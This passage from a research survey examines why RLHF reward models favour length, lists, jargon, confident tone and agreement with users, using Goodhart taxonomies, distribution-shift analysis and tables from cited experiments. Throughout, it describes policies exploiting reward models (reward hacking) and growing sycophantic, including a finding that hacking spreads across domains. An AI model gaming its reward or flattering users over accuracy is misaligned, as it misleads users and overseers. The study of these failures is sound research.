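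They interpret these curves through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divides the law into four kinds. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy score $\hat X$ equals the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

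If noise varies as much as quality does, each additional point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average. Optimization then raises the gold score by less than the proxy score but never lowers it. Because the measured gold score did fall, either the noise violates these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is also present.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the training data breaks down at extreme values. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, although added length stops helping beyond some point. They expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the fall in the gold score, and so for most of $\beta$.

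Causal Goodhart, which they also illustrate with length, can occur without extreme values. Length and quality may be correlated because both depend on how informative an answer is. A proxy that relies on length then selects longer answers that are no better. They expect this effect to resemble the regressional one, which would mean that $\alpha$ captures it. They thought their models were incapable of adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy.

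Length therefore illustrates both the off-distribution failure and one that can occur among ordinary answers. The assignment of each kind to a coefficient is an interpretation of the curves, since Gao and colleagues did not vary one kind while holding the others fixed. But it leads to a useful prediction about repeated retraining. Suppose researchers divide the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

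$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,\big(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d + \beta_{\text{RL}}\log k\big).$$

Fresh labels would thus recover some of the loss from leaving the training distribution, but none of the loss in $\alpha$. If length bias is mainly causal Goodhart, retraining on new comparisons should not remove it.

### Three claims about the training distribution

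Researchers who call length bias an in-distribution failure may be claiming that the reward model errs on held-out pairs, that the policy's answers stay within the range of the training data, or that the link between length and quality stays the same. Each claim can be true without the others.

There is good evidence that reward models make errors on held-out pairs, even when no policy has shifted responses away from the training distribution. Singhal and colleagues' reward models misranked many such pairs. Some of these errors reflect inconsistent labels, but Verhoeven and colleagues also found that reward models rely more on length and related features for unseen pairs than for pairs they trained on.

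Strictly speaking, the policy's answers always stay within the training range. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero, so no answer lies outside the support of the policy that wrote the training pairs. The practical question is whether the training data contained enough similar answers.

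Judged by length alone, the policies' outputs probably stayed within the training distribution. On WebGPT, PPO raised the mean length from 100 to 230 tokens, and the answers in the preference data averaged 169, so more than half of the increase brought the policy closer to the training mean. The same is true on Stack, where the mean rose from 203 to 257 tokens and the training answers averaged 236, although the evaluation cut off long answers. On RLCD, however, the policy started at 59 tokens, already above the training mean of 45, and moved further from it, to 94.

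These comparisons use mean lengths, which don't show the range, so they can only suggest how familiar the final lengths were. If the standard deviation in RLCD were half the mean and lengths followed a normal distribution, an answer of 94 tokens would be 2.2 standard deviations above average. About 1.5 percent of the dataset's 80,000 answers, or some 1,200, would be at least that long. By similar arithmetic, the shift of 1.1 standard deviations on dialogues in Park and colleagues' DPO models corresponds to a length that one in seven answers would exceed, which is hardly unfamiliar. The shift of 2.7 on summaries corresponds to a length that about one in 290 would exceed. Answers can also be unfamiliar in ways other than length. For example, a 230-token answer full of padding may be unlike any 230-token answer in the training data.

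Best-of-n sampling avoids most of this uncertainty, since the reference policy writes every candidate. The KL divergence has a simple formula that depends only on $n$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

When the best of $n = 4$ answers is selected, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.64 nats. No answer can become more than four times as probable as it was under the reference policy, because it has only four chances to appear. If the reward model's scores correlate with length at 0.72, as they did for WebGPT, and both are normally distributed, the best of four answers is on average 0.74 standard deviations longer than the mean. The longer of two random answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. So if the reference policy also wrote the preference pairs, a reward model can select for length while scoring no answers unlike those in its training data.

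Singhal and colleagues' longest-of-8 baseline picks the longest of eight answers. On WebGPT, the chosen answers did no better than the starting model's, even though they were still shorter on average than the training answers. A reward model that relied heavily on length would make many of the same choices.

The argument is weaker for large $n$. The reference policy would almost never produce an answer that scores highest out of 60,000, and Gao and colleagues' 90,000 training pairs, spread over many prompts, can have included few such answers. Their best-of-n results at large $n$ therefore fit the off-distribution account, even though every candidate came from the policy that generated the training data.

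The claim that length and quality stay linked in the same way has the least support, and the link seems to have changed before optimization began. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won less often than the longer answer had in the preference data, by about 8 points on WebGPT, 3 on Stack and 11 on RLCD. It should have won somewhat more often, because the length gap between the longest of eight answers and a random one is usually larger than the gap between two random answers. The comparison is loose because simulated annotators judged the model's answers while other sources supplied the original labels, but any bias toward length in the simulated annotators would have raised the longest answers' win rates.

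One likely reason is that the starting model did not write most of the training answers, so its long answers may not contain what the long training answers did. Optimization can further weaken the link between length and quality by adding padding. This is a distribution shift in Geirhos's sense, because a spurious feature no longer correlates with the label, but it can happen entirely at lengths seen in training. Much of the disagreement between the two accounts comes from using "out of distribution" for both this change and a shift to lengths not seen in training.

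### What a gold model hides

If the gold model itself favors length, Gao and colleagues' design cannot reveal a preference for length that the proxy has copied from it. In the earlier illustration, optimization raised quality by 1 standard deviation and length by 3. Suppose that readers lose half a point for each standard deviation of added length, so their true gain is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. If the gold model learned from hurried annotators and gives length a positive weight of 0.2, its score rises by $1 + 0.6 = 1.6$, and the experiment would show an improvement although readers are worse off.

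A larger proxy would reproduce any length bias in the gold model more closely, and by this measure that would count as greater robustness. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of their work is that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. They also mention that, in other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, optimized policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. That makes it plausible, though not certain, that a reward model from the same project is biased toward length.

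However, a gold model hides only the errors it shares with the proxy. In the example with a noisy reading of quality, the labels depended on quality alone, but the reward model still gave length a large weight. A gold model that ignored length would expose that error as soon as optimization exploited it. Gold-model experiments can therefore detect a proxy that relies on length more than the gold model does, but they cannot detect annotators who reward length by mistake. To find out how much length bias a particular gold model hides, researchers could measure how strongly its scores correlate with length among answers that careful human judges rate as equal in quality.

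### When shift causes bias

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. If a reward model can represent the true reward exactly and the training distribution covers the new answers, covariate shift does not bias the model in large samples, because the best fit on the training answers is also the best fit on the new ones. With such coverage, systematic error arises only if the model is misspecified, meaning that it can only approximate the true reward.

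An invented example shows how shift and misspecification combine. Suppose that true quality depends only on length, $R(\ell) = 0.5\,\ell - 0.125\,\ell^2$, and that $\ell$ follows a standard normal distribution in the training data. Quality improves up to $\ell = 2$ and then declines. A linear reward model fitted by least squares learns a slope of 0.5. If optimization raises the mean length by $m$ without changing its variance, the mean learned score rises by $0.5\,m$, but mean true quality changes by $0.5\,m - 0.125\,m^2$. At $m = 2$, the learned score rises by 1 and true quality rises by 0.5, while at $m = 4$ the learned score rises by 2 and true quality is the same as before optimization.

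Refitting the line on answers around $m = 2$ gives a slope of zero, so the refitted model would not reward a policy at that point for lengthening its answers further. Given enough of the original data, a reward model with a squared term could have learned the whole curve without a second fit. In this example, "longer is better" is a shortcut, since it works on data like the training data. It does harm only because optimization moves the policy away from such data, so the two accounts describe the same failure.

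The shift during policy training may not be purely a covariate shift for a reward model that cannot read quality well. People's opinion of a given text does not change during policy training, so the shift is purely covariate if the input is the full text. But a network may in effect read only length and a rough impression of quality. Padding then changes how good an answer with a given length and rough impression is, and reweighting the training data by length will not teach the network to recognize padding.

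### Retraining on the policy's distribution

Ackermann and colleagues describe overoptimization as covariate shift under misspecification and apply the standard correction, importance weighting. They keep the original preference pairs and labels but give more weight to pairs that the current policy $\pi^i$ is more likely to write than the initial policy $\pi^1$ was:

$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)}$$

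With unlimited data, minimizing the weighted loss gives the best available reward model for the current policy. The first test used a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a reward network of only four hidden units, too small to fit the bumpy true reward. Ordinary PPO improved at first and then got worse. Retraining the reward model with new weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

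They then applied the method to language models, using an eight-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The table gives win rates against reference answers, as scored by that model.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Standard RL | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
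| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries, and they persisted when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both annotator and judge. At first sight, this strongly supports the off-distribution account, because retraining helped without new labels.

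The details weaken that reading. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model, they also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, which lets the policy move further. With one run per method, PPO won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Changing the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5 percent. The full method reached 68.6 percent after one retraining and 71.7 percent after two. So most of the improvement did not require a corrected reward model, and the rest is not much larger than the variation between random seeds in their main experiment.

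The correction was also very mild. Exact importance weights vary so much that they make training unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight was then 1.0023, and a pair that had become $10^{20}$ times less probable still had a weight of about 0.955. Flattening the weights less did not consistently improve results. Because the weights were so close to equal, covariate correction probably does not explain the gains on language tasks.

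The experiments provide even less evidence about length. The paper does not report how long the answers became, and the chatbot data limited them to 106 tokens. If the gold model or GPT-4.1 nano gives longer answers higher scores, the final scores would reflect that bias too.

Huang and colleagues update part of the reward model throughout training and give it access to the policy's internal representations. For each prompt, they label the answer the reward model scores highest as preferred and the one it scores lowest as rejected, so if it favors length, the labels will too. These updates adapt the reward model to the policy's new answers but give it no independent evidence about which are better. On AlpacaEval, the method raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 2.9 to 6.1, so some of the gain may have come with longer answers.

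### Limited data as a third cause

The guarantee that covariate shift is harmless for a correctly specified model also assumes a large sample. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study what happens when comparisons are scarce. In their theoretical model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, no policy can gain more than

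$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The term in $M$ has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the data say nothing about the others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. Optimizing beyond about $\log(pM)$ nats brings no further benefit, even though this model contains neither a spurious feature nor a reward model of the wrong form.

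They tested the dependence on $M$ with best-of-n selection up to $n = 8{,}192$, using the same policy to generate the candidates and the training pairs. As the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score across $n$ increased roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\log M$ fit almost as well. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

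Scarce data can explain why optimization stops helping, but not why answers consistently grow longer, since random errors should favor short answers about as often as long ones. The off-distribution account has the same problem. If the reward model scored unfamiliar answers arbitrarily, different runs would drift in different directions. Instead, reward models for helpfulness tend to lengthen answers, while Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness model did not. The drift is consistent and depends on the preference data, which suggests that the reward model learned a rule from that data. Optimization may then push answers beyond the range where the rule holds, as in Gao and colleagues' example of extremal Goodhart.

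### Frozen and refitted rewards

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) compares a frozen reward with one that is repeatedly refitted as the policy changes. The reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 from the policy's own answers. The classifier uses only eight features of each answer, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. The more an answer resembles the demonstrations on these features, the higher its reward. The classifier is a logistic regression on the features, their squares and their products, so anyone can inspect its coefficients.

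The main experiment used a three-billion-parameter policy already trained to imitate the demonstrations. The frozen classifier gave positive weights to both length and squared length. Under this reward, the policy's mean length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored the policy's answer above a demonstration in about 92 percent of comparisons. When the classifier was regularly refitted on the policy's recent answers, the mean length stayed near 648 tokens.

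A language model then compared each final policy with the original model as it was before any imitation training. The policy trained with the frozen reward won 58.1 percent of comparisons, and the one trained with the refitted reward won 85.8 percent. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features and repeated both runs, the win rates were 83.7 percent with the frozen reward and 84.6 percent with the refitted one.

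These four runs support a combination of the two accounts. Refitting the reward prevented the runaway growth in answer length, which fits the view that the frozen reward failed on answers outside its training data. But freezing did almost no damage when the classifier had no access to length, so distribution shift alone was not enough. The harm required both a feature the policy could exploit and a frozen reward. When the policy had not first imitated the demonstrations, the gap between the frozen and refitted rewards was smaller (67.0 against 72.1 percent), and its answers showed no comparable growth.

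The result does not carry over directly to reward models trained on preferences. Refitting this classifier corrects excessive length almost automatically, because once the policy writes longer answers than the demonstrations, length helps the classifier identify the policy's answers. Refitting a reward model on new preference pairs may not correct it, because the model will continue to favor length if annotators choose the longer of two overlong answers. The intervals Wiliński and colleagues report account only for the choice of test prompts, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

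### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The easiest test would use best-of-$n$ with small values of $n$. Researchers would train a reward model on pairs from the reference policy, let it choose among four new answers from that policy, and ask careful human judges whether the longer choices are better. Repeating this with larger $n$ would show when the reward model starts choosing length that doesn't improve the answer. The shortcut explanation predicts this already at $n = 4$, where the KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.64 nats, whereas the off-distribution account predicts it only once $n is large enough that the chosen answers are rare under that policy.

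A second experiment could vary the two suspected causes independently. Researchers would build four preference datasets from the same prompts, with the longer answer winning either half or two thirds of the time and answer lengths covering either a narrow or a wide range. The labels would have to come from a source whose weight on length is known and preferably zero. Researchers would then train a reward model on each dataset, optimize a policy against each model to the same KL divergence, and compare the length and quality of the policies' answers. If answers grew more when the longer answer had won more often in the training data, the result would favor the shortcut explanation. If they grew more when the training data covered a narrow range of lengths, it would favor distribution shift. If they grew much longer only when both conditions were present, the cause would be the kind of misspecification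 in the straight-line example.

Collecting new labels during PPO would test Gao and colleagues' prediction about retraining. One group of runs would retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's answers, and a control group would retrain it on the same number of new comparisons of the initial policy's answers, so that the amount of data could not explain a difference. If distribution shift is the main problem, answers should stop getting longer in the first group but not in the control group. If the annotators reward length, answers should keep getting longer in both groups, and only labels from judges who have checked whether the added text is useful would stop the growth.

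## Lists, formatting, confident tone and other features

Besides writing longer responses, assistants trained on preferences tend to use lists and bold text, sound confident and agree with the user. Shortcut learning might explain these habits too, but each needs the same three pieces of evidence as length: the feature correlates with preference in the training data, the reward model relies on it, and the policy produces more of it. Researchers have found all three for lists and bold text, but at least one is missing or uncertain for confident tone and for agreement with the user.

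### Lists, bold text and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared the formatting of preferred and rejected answers in several preference datasets. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with lists, bold text and exclamation marks, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, which people did not. But the preferred answers were also longer, so some of their extra formatting may have come with the extra length. In the dataset with human votes, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected answers averaged 160.

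The researchers tested whether models respond to the formatting itself by removing each pattern from answers that contained it, which gave 200 matched pairs per pattern. A model that ignored formatting would choose the formatted version about half the time. The table shows the percentage of the time that seven preference models chose the formatted version, counting a tie as half.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
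|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 |
| Zephyr (DPO) | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 |

Six of the seven favored bold text, but they shared no preference about emojis. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's biases match its training data. The match is good for FsfairX, which does not favor exclamation marks and was trained on data where they were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Zephyr is a counterexample because it chose the version with exclamation marks in 72 percent of pairs, although in its training data they were slightly more common in rejected answers (24.0 percent) than in preferred ones (22.5 percent).

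In another experiment, researchers created the correlation on purpose. They deleted every answer with lists or bold text from a training set, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had one of these features and the rejected one was the same answer without it. A reward model trained on the cleaned data alone chose the answer with a list in 51 percent of matched pairs. This rose to 71.5 percent when the added pairs made up 0.14 percent of the data, and to 77.5 percent when they made up 0.7 percent. For bold text, adding 0.7 percent raised the figure from 57.5 to 88 percent.

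A very small amount of data can therefore create a format bias, but these pairs are unusually effective at creating one. The two answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so a reward model must use formatting to lower its loss on them. In natural pairs the answers usually differ in content too, so the same amount of data might have less effect.

The policy, Llama-3-8B, already used many lists and much bold text, and it used more of both after DPO on pairs ranked by these reward models. Bold text increased more when the reward model was trained on the added bold pairs. Methods that keep collecting answers from the current policy, such as PPO and repeated rounds of DPO, increased formatting more than a single round of DPO. The first 20,000 pairs in repeated DPO had about the same effect as 60,000 pairs in a single round.

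### What people think of the same changes

A preference for formatting is a flaw only if people do not share it, and the matched pairs above have no human ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) collected such ratings for five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions in a pair had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

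On average, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 percent of cases. The reward models disagreed in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness but in only about 15 percent for lists. They chose the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time, about as often as people did.

Under the causal definition, a list was therefore not a spurious feature for these questions, because adding one made people judge the answer to be better. Without the human ratings, a figure of 89.5 percent would have looked like a severe bias. But most of the questions were short and factual, such as one about the benefits of exercise, where a list is convenient. The result provides little evidence about whether people want lists in an argument or a letter of condolence, and a policy rewarded for lists may use them there too.

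Jargon looks more like a true shortcut. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. The figure for lists was 65.5 percent, which is higher than the figure for length in any of Singhal and colleagues' datasets. The reward models turned jargon's slight advantage into a strong preference that people did not share. Across all five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy, so it is still an assumption that optimization increases jargon.

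Two details of the method probably inflate the disagreement. Raters could declare a tie, but the measure counts any majority that did not favor the altered answer as a vote against it. A reward model that picks one of two equally good answers can therefore appear to contradict people who saw no difference. The rewriting also changed more than one feature at once. In the paper's example of added length, the answer also gains jargon, with "strengthens muscles" becoming "muscular fortification through resistance training", and new information about jogging, cycling and how long to exercise.

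### Confident tone

*One Bias After Another* tested whether five reward models penalize answers that express uncertainty. It compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A reward model may reasonably score a correct answer higher when it is stated directly, but it should still rank a hedged correct answer above a wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one.

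The reward models often failed on both counts. When the correct answer included the hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for the oldest model to 30.6 for the smallest of three Skywork models. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and dataset, the model chose the confident wrong answer over the hedged correct one more often than not. In 19 of the 20, it preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it.

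The penalty hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On a general-knowledge test, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the direct version of the correct answer in 99.7 percent of the cases where it had ranked the plain answers correctly and in 98.6 percent of the cases where it had ranked them wrongly. A person who did not know the answer would have more reason to welcome the warning than someone who did.

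In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias toward high numerical confidence scores. They added a random confidence score to the end of each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two answers were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently favored the one with the high score, even for answers that the benchmark marked as worse.

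Language models also state more confidence after preference training. Leng and colleagues asked two models to give a confidence score with each answer on a multiple-choice test. The scores were spread over the scale before the training and concentrated near the top afterwards.

An experiment links this change to the reward model. The researchers retrained a reward model to favor high confidence scores on good answers and low ones on bad answers. On the same prompts, PPO with the retrained model produced policies whose stated confidence matched their accuracy better than PPO with the original model did. But ordinary PPO also worsened this match when none of its added prompts asked for a confidence score. Directly rewarding high confidence scores is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, and the policy may have learned a more general confident manner.

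Leng and colleagues note that preference data generally contain no stated confidence scores, so a reward model can hardly have learned from them that a 9 is better than a 2. It may have extended a preference for an assured tone to high confidence scores, or it may treat a high score as a good rating of the answer. Zhang and colleagues' counts give the first possibility slight support, because an affirmative tone appeared in 7.3 percent of the answers that people preferred and 6.5 percent of those they rejected. But an affirmative tone is not the same as an absence of hedging, and neither paper on confidence counts hedges in preferred and rejected answers.

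*One Bias After Another* reports another bias that is even harder to trace to preference data. On multiple-choice questions, reward models were more accurate when the correct answer was in certain positions. The oldest model favored the last option, and the other four tended to favor the first over the last. Reward models rarely train on multiple-choice questions, so the bias probably doesn't come from a correlation between position and preference in the training data. Calling every such bias a shortcut would assume a cause that nobody has found.

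### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is harder to explain as shortcut learning because annotators may prefer it. With an ordinary shortcut, the labels are correct but the reward model learns the wrong rule from them. If annotators rate an agreeable answer higher because it is pleasant to hear, the reward model has learned the rule they used, and the error is in the labels.

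The human ratings in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggest that training a reward model to disfavor sycophancy can make it a worse predictor of what people choose. People chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it somewhat less often. Language models acting as judges chose it in about 75 to 85 percent of pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models to disfavor sycophancy, the models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent.

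Those questions asked about opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, so they often had no correct answer. *One Bias After Another* used factual questions instead and added the user's own guess. It kept only questions for which the reward model ranked the correct answer first without the guess. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favored it in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Annotators' taste in opinions can't explain why the models switched away from the correct answer.

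Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representations greatly reduced the penalty for hedging but did not solve sycophancy. On a set of reasoning tasks, it lowered one Skywork model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 percent, but it also lowered the rate at which a correct suggestion helped that model on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. In another reward model, it increased agreement with wrong suggestions on mathematics from 75.6 to 88.7 percent. Agreement seems to share a direction with useful information, which is plausible because users are often right.

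*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* assumes that sycophancy, like length, does not affect the true reward. Its training objective keeps whatever predicts the preference labels in the part of the network that determines the score, and pushes it out of the other part. If annotators consistently reward agreement, this objective gives the network a reason to treat agreement as a cause of quality, and the method has no independent way to detect that the labels are wrong.

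Policies can become more sycophantic when trained with a reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained three language models with PPO, using a reward model built from human preferences, and tested whether each policy kept a correct answer when the user disagreed. The sycophancy rate of one model rose from 34.1 to 67.6 percent, and the rates of the other two also roughly doubled.

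This does not prove that the reward model rewarded agreement. In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues trained a policy only to exploit the reward for writing code, and it became 22.5 percent more sycophantic even though nothing had directly rewarded agreement. They interpret this as a sign that reward hacking in one area can spread to another.

### Evidence for each link

The table compares these features with length. "Shown" means that at least one experiment or count directly supports a link, even if the link does not hold for every model.

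| Feature | Goes with preference in the data | Reward model relies on it | Policy produces more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Lists and bold text | Shown, but people often want lists | Shown with matched pairs | Shown, including with planted bias |
| Emojis | Shown for GPT-4's labels, not for people's | Varies from strong liking to strong dislike | Assumed |
| Jargon | Shown, but weak | Shown with rewritten answers | Assumed |
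| Vagueness | Assumed | Shown with rewritten answers | Assumed |
| Lack of hedging | Assumed | Shown on factual questions | Assumed |
| High stated confidence | Assumed; the data rarely contain it | Shown with identical answers | Shown, partly through the reward model |
| Agreement with the user | Uncertain; annotators may want it | Shown on factual questions | Shown, but the cause is uncertain |

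The gaps in the first column matter most, because a correlation in the training data distinguishes shortcut learning from other explanations of the same behavior. A reward model's reliance on a feature could also come from the language model it was trained from, or from another feature the researchers did not measure.

### Separating features that occur together

Long answers tend to have more lists, bold text and paragraphs, so a reward model that responds only to length will appear to reward all three. Suppose that length and the number of lists have a correlation of 0.5, and that the reward rises by 0.3 for each standard deviation of length and does not otherwise depend on lists. In a regression on lists alone, the reward will appear to rise by 0.15 for each standard deviation of lists. Including both features in the regression fixes this in principle, but the estimates become less precise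 as the correlation grows. At a correlation of 0.9, it takes about five times as many answers to measure each effect as precisely as if the features were uncorrelated.

The reward model FsfairX, for example, chose the version with exclamation marks only 28.5 percent of the time in Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, although it appeared to show a clear preference for exclamation marks on ordinary test pairs. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found that on ordinary pairs it was right 90.8 percent of the time when the better answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1 percent when it had fewer.

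Length probably explains part of the contradiction. When Shinoda and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty for each character, accuracy rose from 71.1 to 77.3 percent on pairs where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, and from 75.6 to 86.6 percent on pairs where it had fewer paragraphs. The penalty depended only on length, so much of the apparent bias about paragraphs must have been due to length or something correlated with it. The remaining gap for exclamation marks may have other causes, such as those pairs being harder to judge.

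Correcting several features at once is also difficult. Shinoda and colleagues' method suppresses the internal units most strongly correlated with each of five features: length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the overlap in wording between prompt and answer. They expected it to raise accuracy on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, but accuracy fell slightly. They suggest that the five corrections may interfere with one another.

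Features that occur together also grow together under optimization. If the features of the reference policy's answers follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with weights $w$, the optimal policy's averages shift by

$$\Delta\mu = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\, w.$$

In the earlier illustration, length had a weight of 0.3 in the reward and $\beta$ was 0.1, which made the policy's answers 3 standard deviations longer. If the number of lists has a weight of zero but a correlation of 0.5 with length, it still rises by 1.5 standard deviations.

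Something like this may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Their reward model trained on the cleaned data chose lists in only 51 percent of matched pairs, but the policy trained on its rankings still increased its use of lists and bold text. An increase in a policy's use of lists is therefore weak evidence that the reward model favors them. The comparison between reward models is stronger evidence, because adding pairs that rewarded bold text led the policy to use more of it.

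### Automated searches for unknown biases

In all of these experiments, researchers tested a feature they already suspected. Two papers from 2026 try to find such features automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) searches a labeled dataset for text features that predict the label. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, it found several known cues without instructions to look for them. In the part that tests whether an answer stays on topic, nine of the ten strongest features concerned length, formatting or other properties beyond word choice, and these mostly predicted that an answer was rejected. Headings helped predict the label in the part on factual accuracy, as did an instructional opening in the part on mathematics.

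These findings concern only the first link, since the search on RewardBench 2 did not involve a reward model. Some of the cues are also legitimate. In the safety part, the strongest feature was an apologetic refusal, which had an odds ratio of 161 with the preferred answer. Refusing is often the correct response to a dangerous request, so a reward model that favored refusals there might have learned what the benchmark was meant to test. A search for predictive features can't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate cues unless someone decides what the right answer should depend on.

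*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from the reward model instead. It generates possible reasons why one answer scored higher than another, then filters them using altered answers. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, it identified six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and quantified uncertainty. Redundant elaboration is close to length bias, and prestigious language resembles the jargon studied in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

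The preference for quantified uncertainty is more surprising, since the reward models in *One Bias After Another* penalized doubt. The two results may be compatible, because a precise margin of error can sound expert while "I'm not entirely sure" sounds unprepared. They also come from different reward models. In *RewardExplainer*, three reward models retrained using the discovered biases improved on two tests of bias and largely kept their general accuracy. This suggests that the candidate biases capture something real, but 50 pairs are too few to show how common each one is, and improvement after retraining on all of them does not establish that each is a separate bias.

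## Methods for removing length from the reward

If length is a shortcut, a reward model that can no longer use it should do better on pairs where length does not predict quality, so every method for removing length from the reward also tests the shortcut explanation. In the noisiest case of the earlier example with a noisy reading of quality, ignoring length raised accuracy from 57 to 60 percent when length was uninformative, but lowered it from 64 to 60 percent on pairs like those in training. A successful method should therefore also lose a little accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source as its training data.

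A lower correlation between reward and length is much weaker evidence. Several methods minimize this correlation directly, so a low value shows only that the optimization succeeded. Random scores would also have zero correlation with length, and Singhal and colleagues' length-balanced reward model for WebGPT was not much better than random.

### Remedies from classification

Research on classifiers offers two general remedies. Group-robust training sorts the examples into groups by label and spurious feature, such as cows on grass and cows elsewhere. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which can be low even if the network fails on every cow on a beach. Group-robust training minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. For preference pairs, the objective is

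$$\min_\theta\,\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

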